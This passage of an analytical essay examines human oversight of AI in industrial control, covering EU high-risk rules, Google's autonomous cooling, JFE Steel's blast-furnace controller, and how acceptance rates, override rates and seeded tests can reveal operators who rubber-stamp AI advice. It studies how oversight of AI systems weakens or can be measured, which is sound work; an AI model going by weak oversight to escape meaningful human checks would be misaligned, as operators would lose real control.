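In one example, the European Commission's draft gives the human decision more weight than its general principles would suggest. An AI system predicts power cuts and warns a grid control centre, where an operator can switch loads to prevent them. The Commission doesn't count the system as high-risk because it doesn't act by itself, is only one precaution among several, and merely adds to the control centre's options. The Commission also points out, correctly, that a false warning creates no power cut. But the example doesn't consider that a missed warning might allow one, or that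 an operator who switches loads whenever the system advises it could cause trouble after a false warning.

In a contrasting example, an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk, although people make those decisions too. The Commission seems to care more about how critical the function is than about who makes the final decision. For water, the draft treats an AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system as high-risk, while McCann FitzGerald report that software meant only to improve performance, efficiency or cost falls outside the category.

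Much coagulant and disinfectant advice appears to be exempt because suppliers sell it to save chemicals. The draft guidelines count promotional material and instructions as evidence of a system's intended purpose, so a supplier can't secure the exemption with a clause excluding high-risk uses if the rest of its material promotes them. A plant that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk may take on the supplier's legal duties.

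The Omnibus, adopted after the draft, makes the exemption more explicit but adds an important exception. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or user assistance isn't a safety component unless its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety". Suppose a dosing adviser recommends too little disinfectant for drinking water. The underdosed water reaches people's taps if the operator enters the number, but not if he notices the error and refuses. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether a supplier may count on the operator to catch the error, and a supplier that wants to do so would need evidence of how often operators follow wrong advice.

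## The case for limited automatic control over routine approval

If operators enter every number the software recommends, the plant could let the software enter the numbers itself and focus on limiting what the software can do. This arrangement can be justified even if the AI is sometimes wrong, as long as well-chosen limits prevent more harm than an operator who approves everything.

Suppose the coagulant software can only set doses between 25 and 40 milligrams per litre, and can change the dose by at most 4 milligrams per litre an hour. A dirty sensor pushes the calculated dose from 30 to 44. The limits let the dose rise only to 34 in the first hour and never above 40, whereas an operator who routinely approves recommendations would have accepted the full 44. The limits reduce the fault's effect even if nobody notices it, including when the operator is tired at the end of a night shift.

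The limits don't prevent a dose of 36 when 31 would have been enough, but an operator who approves everything wouldn't prevent it either. The limits can also block a correct action. If a flood required a dose of 50, the software would stay at 40 until someone intervened.

The argument so far supports limits, but a plant could put the same limits on its recommendations and still require the operator's approval. The case for automatic control therefore also depends on the drawbacks of approval. Reading and entering every change takes time, and a tired operator can introduce an error that wasn't in the recommendation by typing 39 instead of 36. Engineers may also use approval as an excuse to do without limits, as Green's criticism of human oversight suggests.

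### Google's data-centre cooling

Google gave up manual approval mainly because of the effort it required. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory stage. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that recommended actions would stay within the operating limits. When the team turned on the recommendations at a live data centre, energy used for cooling fell by as much as 40 per cent.

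The operators learned from carrying out the recommendations, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they also complained that the work took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without manual implementation (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). In August 2018, the company announced that its AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

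The system worked in a five-minute cycle:

1. Software in the cloud took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and any that broke safety constraints set by the data centre's operators.
4. It sent the best remaining actions to the data centre.
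5. The local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them.

If the AI still broke a safety constraint, the system switched to a neutral state. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules would take over. These protections are much stronger than a person clicking "accept" every five minutes, though a faulty sensor could defeat both checks if both relied on its reading.

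Google also gave up some savings for safety by keeping the AI within a narrower range. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. The 40 per cent figure from 2016 came from a test with a different measure, so the two figures don't show that automatic control saved less. More importantly, neither post reports how many wrong recommendations operators had caught or how many wrong actions the automatic checks blocked. The operators complained about the work, and Google's move is better evidence that routine approval is tiresome than that automatic control is safer.

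Since that announcement eight years ago, Google and DeepMind have tried a similar method outside Google's own buildings, with the building-controls company Trane. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. Under the AI, cooling used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. The AI kept to the limits on temperatures and other readings about as often as the conventional controller.

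The trials also showed how hard it is to write the limits down. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, and some combinations of constraints left it with no permitted action. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily look at a situation and say whether something was wrong, but that listing every constraint beforehand was very difficult. This is a serious problem for replacing approval with limits, because a person in the loop is good at recognising trouble on sight, though only if they are still looking.

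*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the 2016 figure as still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites. In an Uptime survey of more than 600 data-centre operators, reported by IEEE Spectrum, only one in three would trust AI to control equipment. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's announcements, now runs Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for data centres.

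### JFE Steel's blast furnace

A blast furnace turns iron ore into molten iron. If the iron gets too cold, it can solidify and shut down the furnace, while overheating the iron wastes fuel. Operators can raise the temperature by blowing in more powdered coal, but the full effect takes about eight hours to appear. An operator who adds coal because the iron is too cold may see no improvement for hours, add more, and end up overheating it.

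Masuda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Automation on thermal control of blast furnace*, describe a controller that the Japanese company JFE Steel built to deal with this delay. JFE had already used a similar model to advise its operators. The controller simulates the gas, coke and iron moving through the furnace and predicts the metal's temperature eight hours ahead if nobody changes anything. It then simulates the same period with extra coal, to find out how strongly the furnace would respond. If the predicted temperature is within 5 °C of the target, the controller leaves the coal alone. Otherwise it calculates

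*change in coal ratio = 0.4 × d ÷ s*

where the coal ratio is kilograms of coal per tonne of hot metal, *d* is how far the prediction falls below the 5 °C band (negative if it lies above), and *s* is the rise in temperature from one extra kilogram of coal per tonne. Suppose the prediction is 25 °C too cold, which is 20 °C below the band, and *s* is 2 °C. The controller would add 0.4 × 20 ÷ 2, or 4 kilograms per tonne. Correcting the whole 20 °C at once would take 10 kilograms, so the factor of 0.4 makes the controller cautious.

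A second calculation converts the ratio into a flow of coal. At 6 tonnes of hot metal a minute, an extra 4 kilograms per tonne means 24 kilograms more coal a minute. If production slows, the flow has to fall too, which people can easily miss. In one example of manual operation from the study, production dropped while the coal flow stayed almost constant for nine hours. The furnace got more coal per tonne than intended, and the metal later ran more than 20 °C too hot. The operators had a target ratio, but following it meant repeatedly adjusting the flow by hand.

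The controller repeats its calculations every 15 minutes but waits at least 30 minutes between changes, so that the coal flow can catch up. It shows each proposed change on the operator's screen with a reason, such as an expected fall in temperature because the furnace received less coke four hours earlier. In semiautomatic mode, the controller makes the change only after the operator approves it. In automatic mode, it makes the change unless the operator rejects it within a set time (five seconds in Masuda and colleagues' example). Engineers call these modes management by consent and management by exception, respectively.

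An operator can read the proposal in five seconds and perhaps notice an absurd number, but cannot check an eight-hour forecast in that time, so the right to reject the change is a weak check on the forecast. Because the furnace responds slowly, an operator who notices a mistake half an hour later can still reverse it before most of its effect arrives. A five-second veto would be far more worrying on equipment that responds in a minute.

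When JFE tested the system on a real furnace, the root-mean-square error of the metal's temperature, which measures deviation from the target and gives large misses more weight, was 1.6 °C lower than under manual operation. Masuda and colleagues estimate that the steadier temperature would let JFE lower its target by 2 °C and save a kilogram of coal per tonne. *Automatic Control of Hot Metal Temperature* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2022) reports a 4.6 °C fall in average control error, a different measure.

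The 1.6 °C result came from a test in semiautomatic mode, which the researchers chose in case a malfunction caused a sudden drop in temperature. The operators accepted every action the controller proposed, except when the temperature was more than 35 °C too high or 30 °C too low, or when poor gas flow had kept the air blast low for more than two hours. Within those bounds, the furnace got the same coal as it would have in automatic mode with no vetoes, so the trial is a clear example of approved advice acting as control. But because approval never changed anything within those bounds, the trial can't show whether removing it would be safe in a case where an operator should intervene.

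The operators still controlled the coke and the air blast. During one period of poor raw materials, they added coke to steady the gas flow while the controller handled the coal. Supporters of limited automatic control want this division of work, in which software makes the frequent calculations and people watch for trouble elsewhere.

JFE has since extended the system to all its blast furnaces, according to *鉄鋼業におけるデジタル戦略* (Iizuka, 2026), a JFE researcher's talk on the steel industry's digital strategy. Iizuka says the system now predicts up to 12 hours ahead and that trouble with chilled furnaces has fallen to zero. Automatic temperature control may not be the only reason for that drop, because the system also gives early warning of abnormal gas flow. Iizuka also doesn't say how often the furnaces run in automatic mode.

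### From advisory trial to closed loop

Plants usually approach automatic control in stages. The investment research firm Sacra describes a "shadow mode" in which Phaidra's AI learns how a facility behaves before it may make live decisions. Software may then advise operators, or make changes only with their approval. Once it can change settings itself, engineers begin with tight limits and loosen them later. In a promotional piece by Phaidra, written as an operator's log, the AI spends its first few months of control well inside the limits promised to the customer, which the piece calls overconstraining.

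Suppliers present each stage as a test for the next. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, describes Honeywell's version, in which each step provides "learnings and evidence for the next". Operators see whether the advice matches what is happening in the process, the organisation gains confidence, and some actions move into closed loop. Ford places the assistant at Port Arthur near the start of this path. The far end is a pilot at the petrochemical company Borouge, where an AI agent corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight.

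The plant already records how often operators accept recommendations, but a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that automatic control would be safe. If operators carried out 990 of 1,000 recommendations, automatic control might have changed what happened in only the other ten cases, but those ten could include every dangerous recommendation.

Using operators' acceptance as evidence that the software is good is also somewhat circular, because it works only if the operators would have refused bad advice. If they were checking the advice, closing the loop removes a working safeguard. The case for closing the loop is supposed to be strongest at plants where operators approve by routine, but acceptance there is almost no evidence about the software. Those plants need evidence that doesn't depend on the operators' agreement. Google and JFE both measured what happened to the process, which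 is much better evidence, although it mostly covers ordinary conditions.

Rare conditions are harder to test. If a dangerous combination of faults occurs at random about once in two years, a three-month trial has an 88 per cent chance of missing it. JFE's trial did include poor raw materials and an unstable furnace, but its rules took the controller out of use when the temperature was furthest from the target. That rule is sensible on a working furnace, but it means the trial provides no evidence of how the controller would perform in those conditions.

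Letting the AI control equipment directly can also create new conditions. Luo and colleagues found that Trane's conventional controller had repeated many of the same actions, so a model could predict its records well while ignoring the effects of those actions. The model was unreliable when the AI had to compare actions nobody had tried. An advisory trial can hide the same weakness if operators refuse unusual recommendations, because nobody sees what those actions would have done.

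Suppliers have a commercial interest in moving customers from advice to automatic control. Honeywell sells products for both, and AIST's *JFE, JSW Steel Team Up on Blast Furnace AI Pilot Project* (2024) reports that JFE was providing its furnace system to an Indian steelmaker for a joint demonstration. A supplier can also cite the same acceptance rate first to show that operators are happy with the advice and later to argue that they no longer need to approve it. The suppliers may still be right, and Ford calls for explicit rules on what AI may recommend and what it may execute. But he doesn't say how many wrong actions the Borouge agent proposed, or what stopped them.

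Rare conditions are also a problem for routine approval, since an operator who has accepted every recommendation for a year may accept the one that should be rejected. The advantage of automatic control is that engineers can decide beforehand what happens when the software encounters unfamiliar conditions. The AI company Anthropic made a comparable choice when it replaced routine approvals in its coding assistant with an automated check.

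How well this works depends on what takes over from the AI. In Google's data centres, the conventional rules that had cooled the buildings before the AI took over, so no operator had to step in unexpectedly. A blast furnace has no such fallback, because simple automatic controllers work poorly with its long delays. When JFE's system reaches its limits, operators must take over with less recent practice at setting the coal, when the temperature is already far from its target.

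## What acceptance and override rates can show

An operator who accepts 98 per cent of recommendations may be stopping every error or almost none, because the acceptance rate counts sound and wrong recommendations together, and wrong ones are usually a small share of the total.

### Why the acceptance rate barely moves

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* the acceptance rate for sound recommendations, and *w* the wrong-acceptance rate. (Here *r* is a rate, not a recommended dose as in the earlier formula.) The overall acceptance rate is then

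*A = (1 − e)r + ew*

and out of *N* recommendations, operators carry out *N × e × w* wrong ones.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and operators accept 99 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Operators catch nine of ten wrong recommendations | Operators catch none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-acceptance rate, *w* | 10% | 100% |
| Sound recommendations carried out | about 980 of 990 | about 980 of 990 |
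| Wrong recommendations carried out | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Overall acceptance rate, *A* | 98.1% | 99.0% |

Ten times as many wrong doses reach the process, but the acceptance rate rises by less than one percentage point. It could never rise by more than *e*, however careless the operators became.

If operators refuse a few sound recommendations on a busy day, that can easily hide such a small difference, and so can chance. A plant with eight recommendations a day gets about 240 a month, and with that many, the monthly acceptance rate typically varies by about 0.9 percentage points by chance alone.

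Nor can a plant work backwards from *A* to *w*. Rearranging the formula gives

*w = (A − (1 − e)r) ÷ e*

and dividing by 0.01 magnifies every mistake. If the plant's estimate of *r* were off by a tenth of a percentage point, its estimate of *w* would be off by about ten points.

The one exception is when a plant has measured its model's errors independently and found more errors than refusals. An acceptance rate of nearly 100 per cent, like Pima County's, would then be a warning. For example, if a model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and operators accept 99.5 per cent of its advice, they must be following at least half of its wrong recommendations, because only 99 per cent of its recommendations are sound.

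Researchers who study reliance on AI often avoid the problem by measuring reliance on good and bad outputs separately, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). In the terms used here, they report *r* and *w* instead of *A*.

### More overrides, worse checking

The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject or replace, is an unreliable measure of vigilance. In the example, operators who catch nine errors in ten override about 19 recommendations in 1,000, while operators who catch no errors but refuse one sound recommendation in 20 override about 50. The second group looks more independent but carries out ten times as many wrong recommendations.

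Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who overrode an algorithm's advice on bail. When overriding, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made override decisions no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the study's working-paper version. A judge's override rate alone wouldn't show which group the judge belonged to.

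A high override rate may also reflect poor advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts, depending on the study. People usually conclude that the alert systems have failed, but the paper argues that each override is useful information, because a clinician who knows the patient has chosen something else. That seems right, though the bail study shows that an expert's preference isn't always the better decision.

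A plant can easily review the overrides it already has. Operators who catch nine errors in ten make 19 overrides, about nine of which reject wrong advice, while operators who catch nothing make about ten, all rejecting sound advice. Checking a dozen or so overrides could therefore reveal a difference that the acceptance rate doesn't show. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how organisations use AI, calls the share of overrides that were correct "override accuracy" and says that research has converged on using it alongside the override rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly says of human supervision in general that a high correction rate isn't necessarily desirable, so people also need to review individual cases.

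### Agreement and influence

To separate agreement from influence, researchers often ask people for their own choice before showing them the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures:

- agreement fraction = decisions that match the system ÷ all decisions
- switch fraction = decisions changed to match the system ÷ decisions where the person at first disagreed with it

An operator whose final dose matches the recommendation 98 times in 100 could have a very low or a very high switch fraction. If his own first choice had already matched it 98 times and he kept his own number in the other two cases, his switch fraction is zero. If his first choice had matched it only 60 times and he then switched in 38 of the remaining 40 cases, his switch fraction is 95 per cent.

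*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the first choice already matches the advice can't be used to measure reliance, so the switch fraction leaves them out. If a plant's model imitates its operators, more cases will be excluded this way, and the plant will need many more decisions to measure the advice's influence.

Doses can also move part of the way. The "weight of advice" captures this:

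*weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (advice − first choice)*

If an operator first wanted 31 milligrams per litre, saw a recommendation of 36 and entered 34, the weight is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. This weight is the pull *k* from the earlier argument about operators as actuators, in a form a plant can measure.

Asking operators for their own choice first takes time, and an operator who has just written one down may feel bound to defend it. The alternative is to withhold the advice in some cases chosen at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw the recommendation in only some cases. The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30 per cent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only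 about 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Seeing the recommendation also didn't improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

Recommendations can have a small effect on average but a large one in marginal cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines a natural experiment in which bail judges also received recommendations in some cases but not others. Advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases. An operator choosing between 31 and 36 milligrams of coagulant is also deciding a marginal case.

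A plant that receives eight recommendations a day could hide one at random, record the dose the operator sets unaided, and compare it with the hidden recommendation. If operators' doses are as close to the hidden recommendations as to the visible ones, the advice isn't changing much. The plant should not hide any recommendation whose absence could do harm.

### Right judgements that wrong advice overturned

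The most important kind of influence for safety is wrong advice that changes a correct decision. Medical researchers call this a negative consultation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it among 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience.

Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with help from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level needed for a common type of DNA test.

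In 67 of the 560 second-round estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25 per cent line. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. Those 38 cases, about 7 per cent of the 560, are the negative consultations.

The AI still helped on average. When there was no countdown, it reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A plant could see the same pattern, with doses improving overall while some good decisions get worse. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but the countdown made them more serious, raising their mean error from 19.4 to 27.8 points.

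The 7 per cent is not a wrong-acceptance rate, because its denominator includes every case where the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of the 560 cases (140 is an invented figure), the 38 negative consultations would be 27 per cent of those. *w* would be higher still, because it also includes experts who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong when the AI agreed with them.

The count of 67 switches may also overstate the AI's influence, because some may be ordinary inconsistency. No group repeated the task without AI, and an expert who puts a sample at 27 per cent one week might put it at 23 per cent two weeks later with no advice.

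In the same study, experts gave the AI's number a weight of 0.74 in their final estimate when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could partly tell good advice from poor, but they couldn't ignore the poor advice. The comparison may also overstate how well they could tell the two apart, since a second look can bring an estimate closer to the truth without any help.

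### How a plant could estimate the wrong-acceptance rate

The most direct method is a seeded test, which mixes known wrong recommendations with ordinary ones under safe conditions and counts how many of the wrong ones operators catch. Other fields already do this. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

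A training simulator is the safest place for a plant to start. A live test is possible if something blocks the wrong action before it takes effect, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends for people who approve the actions of AI agents. For example, a simulated sensor fault might lead the screen to recommend 44 milligrams per litre. If the operator enters that dose, the system keeps the previous one and tells him it was a test.

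The wrong recommendations in the test have to be believable, because absurd numbers would make *w* look much better than it is. The operator also needs some way to discover the error, such as a conflicting reading from a second instrument, or the test will measure luck.

Even a perfect score does not show that the true wrong-acceptance rate, *w*, is zero. The chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *w*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest *w* compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence, roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

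| Tests without a miss | Highest *w* still plausible | Wrong actions per 1,000 recommendations if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | up to 1 |
| 60 | about 5% | up to 0.5 |
| 300 | about 1% | up to 0.1 |

Thirty tests are enough to rule out that an operator approves everything, which may be what a plant most needs to know, but too few to show that operators catch 99 errors in 100. Testing much more often could skew the results, because operators who see a wrong recommendation every day will probably check more carefully than those who see one every two weeks.

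The tests also have to be independent. Thirty tests on six operators, five each, aren't 30 separate pieces of evidence, because a careful operator will tend to catch all five. If results from the same operator had a correlation of 0.5, the 30 tests would count as only about ten independent ones, and a perfect score would still allow a *w* of about 26 per cent. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026) reports a result that did not survive correction for this mistake. Its original statistical tests had assumed 24 independent observations.

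Operators may also miss the model's own errors more often than seeded ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure this for AI systems that write and check software. It divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's real errors by its miss rate on errors seeded by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the builder and checker fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail on the same cases.

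At a plant, bad weather could make both the model and the operators less reliable. Suppose the river is calm nine days in ten. On calm days the model is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, and operators miss 5 per cent of wrong recommendations. On stormy days the model is wrong 5.5 per cent of the time, and operators miss 55 per cent of wrong recommendations because they are busy. Over the year the model is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Seeded tests spread evenly over the year would show a miss rate of 10 per cent, so the plant would expect one wrong action per 1,000 recommendations. The real number would be more than three, because most of the model's errors occur when operators are least able to catch them. The plant should therefore test during storms, or at least simulate them.

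Pistillo and colleagues add that seeded tests plausibly overstate detection in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A good result in a simulator is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well operators will detect errors in the control room.

### Reviewing decisions afterwards

Real errors sometimes make it possible to test whether people override bad recommendations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scored calls to a child-welfare hotline and flagged the highest-risk ones as "mandatory" investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers had followed 66 per cent of all mandatory flags, but 57 per cent of those shown in error.

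This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work, even when refusing takes extra effort. The workers could look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned the job before the software arrived. Still, the drop from 66 to 57 per cent is modest. The 57 per cent is also only a rough measure of wrong acceptances, because a family whose correct score fell just below the threshold might have needed an investigation anyway.

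Plants can do the same on purpose by reviewing old recommendations to find which were wrong. They have to include the rejected ones, because reviewing only accepted advice shows what share of it was wrong but not how many wrong recommendations operators stopped. Random sampling is also slow. When operators catch nine errors in ten, a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations has only about a one-in-ten chance of including the single wrong one. Reviewers would do better to check every rejection and then concentrate on accepted advice from days with a known sensor fault or a bad laboratory result.

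Rejected advice is harder to evaluate because nobody carried it out. Ben-Michael and colleagues face this problem in studying bail decisions, since a judge who imposes bail never learns how the person would have behaved without it. At a water plant, though, staff who keep a sample of the raw water can later run jar tests at both the recommended dose and the dose the operator chose.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record defects in AI-generated work, how long each took to discover, and whether a person had reviewed the work. Plants need similar records because some errors take a long time to surface, such as filter damage from overdosing, which may take months to appear. Last month's wrong-acceptance rate will therefore rise as more errors are discovered.

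Decision times are easier to collect, and very short ones can show that no check took place after the advice appeared. An operator who accepts a dose four seconds after opening the recommendation didn't run a jar test in that time, though he may have run one earlier. Long times can't show that a check took place, because an operator who takes ten minutes may have been investigating or may have been on the phone.

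### What to record

None of this is possible if the log has only one box for "accepted". At a minimum, it needs five categories.

| Category | What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The operator entered the recommended value | Acceptance |
| Modified | The operator entered a different value in response | Override, with the size of the change |
| Rejected | The operator refused and kept the existing setting | Override |
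| Expired | The operator opened the recommendation but didn't answer in time | Neither |
| Unseen | Nobody opened it | Neither |

Suppose that out of 1,000 recommendations, operators accept 700, modify 20, reject 10, let 120 expire and never open 150. The acceptance rate is 70 per cent, but operators accepted 96 per cent of the 730 they answered. The other 270 went unanswered mostly because operators were busy or elsewhere, so the 70 per cent figure alone could wrongly suggest that they were fairly critical of the recommendations.

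Unseen advice also distorts *w*, because a wrong recommendation that nobody opens does no harm even though nobody caught it. A plant should therefore calculate *w* separately for the recommendations that operators opened. In an arrangement like JFE's automatic mode, a proposal takes effect unless somebody objects, so the plant has to log unanswered proposals as changes that went ahead.

When an operator modifies a recommendation, the size of the change matters. Changing a recommended 36 to 35.5 is close to acceptance, while changing it to 31 is a disagreement. The log should record the recommended value, the previous setting, the value entered, any reason given, and the times when the recommendation appeared and when the operator opened and answered it. It should also have space for a later judgment on whether the advice was right.

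An operator might ignore a recommendation of 36 at 10:00 and enter 31 at 10:20, or accept the 36 and change it back after looking at the river. To count either as an override, the software has to link the later change to the earlier recommendation, and *Adoption Telemetry* warns that working systems often don't record that link. A simple rule would be to link every change to the same setpoint made before the next recommendation arrives, then have a person check the doubtful cases.

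### When acceptance becomes a target

The operators who catch nine errors in ten accept 98.1 per cent of the advice. If their manager set a target of 99 per cent, they could meet it by dropping half of their 19 or so objections per 1,000 recommendations. About half of those objections are right, but the operators don't know which ones when they decide. If they dropped objections at random, the number of wrong recommendations they carry out would rise from one to between five and six per 1,000, and the manager might read the higher acceptance rate as growing trust in the software.

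Operators could also meet the target without changing the doses they use. They could accept a recommendation and quietly change the setting afterwards, or let it expire if the plant counts only answered recommendations. This would affect safety less, but it would make the log useless as evidence.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says overriding should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". That rules out rewarding operators for accepting recommendations. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better, because operators could most easily meet it by rejecting some sound advice when little depends on it.

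A target for catching seeded errors is more sensible, because it rewards something useful to the plant. Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure of this kind for people who authorise important decisions at AI companies. But if whoever designs the tests also has to report good results, the easiest way to improve the score is to seed errors that nobody could miss.

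## How often plant operators follow advice

Those who call an operator's approval a formality assume that operators accept nearly every recommendation. At the Pima County wastewater plant, they apparently do. Few other plants have published anything as definite. Practitioners in refining often complain that operators do the opposite and switch off the software meant to help them.

### JFE Steel's coal guidance

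Before JFE Steel built its automatic coal controller, the company gave blast-furnace operators guidance on when to add or cut coal. The older form of this guidance relied on a physical model of the furnace similar to the later controller's. It worked poorly with new types of ore, whose properties nobody had measured. It also failed when the ore and coke got stuck on their way down the furnace, because the model assumed they sank smoothly.

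Skilled operators could often handle these situations, so Hashimoto, Masuda and Yasuhara trained a neural network to imitate them (*An Operator Behavior Model for Thermal Control of Blast Furnace*, 2022). Its input is the past 32 hours of five measurements that operators said they watched, such as the temperature of the gas leaving the top of the furnace. Its output is one of three actions: add coal, cut coal or leave it unchanged. Operators usually change the coal by 5 kilograms per tonne of iron at a time, so they only need to know the direction.

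Operators also make mistakes, which the researchers didn't want the network to learn. In one example, operators cut the coal even though a reading that gives early warning of cooling had been falling for five hours, and the iron ended up more than 50 °C below its target. The researchers relabelled a cut as "leave it alone" if the iron was more than 10 °C too cold ten hours later, and did the same for an increase if the iron was more than 10 °C too hot ten hours later.

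The new guidance combined the network with the physical model. It recommended a change if either of them did, but none if they recommended opposite changes. During 12 days on a working furnace, operators "mostly followed the guidance", though the text gives no percentage. The network also recommended changes that the physical model missed, once when material got stuck and once after a change of ore.

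Hashimoto and colleagues then compared 624 cases. They counted a recommendation as followed if operators acted within an hour of seeing it, and checked the iron's temperature ten hours after the recommendation. The root-mean-square error was 1.3 °C lower when operators had followed the combined guidance than when they hadn't. The difference for the older guidance alone was 0.1 °C over the same period.

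Operators chose which recommendations to follow, so these results don't show that they should have followed the new guidance more often. If they mostly didn't follow it when the furnace was already running abnormally, the error in those cases might have been large whatever they did.

The difference could also be smaller because operators refused bad advice and did something better, which would keep the error small in those cases too. The 0.1 °C result could therefore mean that the older advice was no better than the operators' own choices, or that the operators were good at spotting its mistakes.

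The one-hour rule is reasonable, because operators watched the guidance screen constantly and acted about once an hour when the furnace needed it. But it counts operators as following the advice even if they were about to add coal anyway, and leaves out those who agree after checking the advice for 70 minutes. It also does not distinguish refused advice from advice that an operator never got round to answering.

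### Advice that resembles past practice

A network trained to imitate operators will sometimes agree with them without influencing them. Hashimoto and colleagues tested theirs on 720 half-hourly records held out from training, and its choice matched the operators' 71 per cent of the time. But operators made no change to the coal in about 77 per cent of those records, so software that never recommended a change would have matched them more often.

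The matches on actual changes are more informative. When the network called for more or less coal, the operators had made the same change in only about 37 per cent of cases. This figure estimates how often operators would appear to follow the network's advice without having seen it. If "mostly followed" means well over half, imitation alone probably doesn't explain why operators followed the guidance. The estimate is rough because the physical model also made recommendations during the 12 days and may have agreed with operators more or less often than the network did.

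The network also reacted late when operators changed the coal quickly. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that operators can see the colour and particle size of the raw materials, which the plant's data don't include, and act before the measurements change. Some of the advice operators didn't follow may have arrived after they had dealt with the problem.

Since January 2019, Suncor Energy, a Canadian oil-sands company, has used software that recommends setpoints across a whole site. Kalagnanam, Phan and colleagues (2022) explain in *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* that the software learns from sensor data how the parts of the plant behave, then looks for settings that would produce more barrels a day. It keeps its recommendations close to how the plant has run in the past, so operators should find most of them familiar, which makes them more likely to accept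 the recommendations whether or not they check them.

The paper's abstract puts the value of the system at tens of millions of dollars a year but gives no acceptance rate. All ten authors worked at IBM, so the estimate comes from the supplier. The acceptance rate can't be inferred from it, because a few recommendations about a bottleneck might produce most of the extra oil. If the estimate is based on what the advice could earn instead of measured production, operators could have followed little of it. Daily Oil Bulletin's *Energizing The Oil And Gas Industry With AI*, an article sponsored by IBM, describes a similar system covering 35 plants at an unnamed Canadian producer, also without acceptance data.

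Liveline Technologies, a company in Michigan, has made closeness to past practice part of how it selects its software. It supplies AI that controls polymer processing at car-parts factories. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe how the company trains several control policies (a policy turns sensor readings into settings) and deploys the one with the highest score:

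*score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × stability − 0.5 × distance from the settings actually used*

The reward measures how well the policy keeps the product on target and within its limits, but half of the weight goes to staying near established practice. Liveline calls this part an operator-trust term. When the company removed it at one factory for six months, operators overrode 23 per cent of the policies, although all the policies had passed the tests for accuracy and stability.

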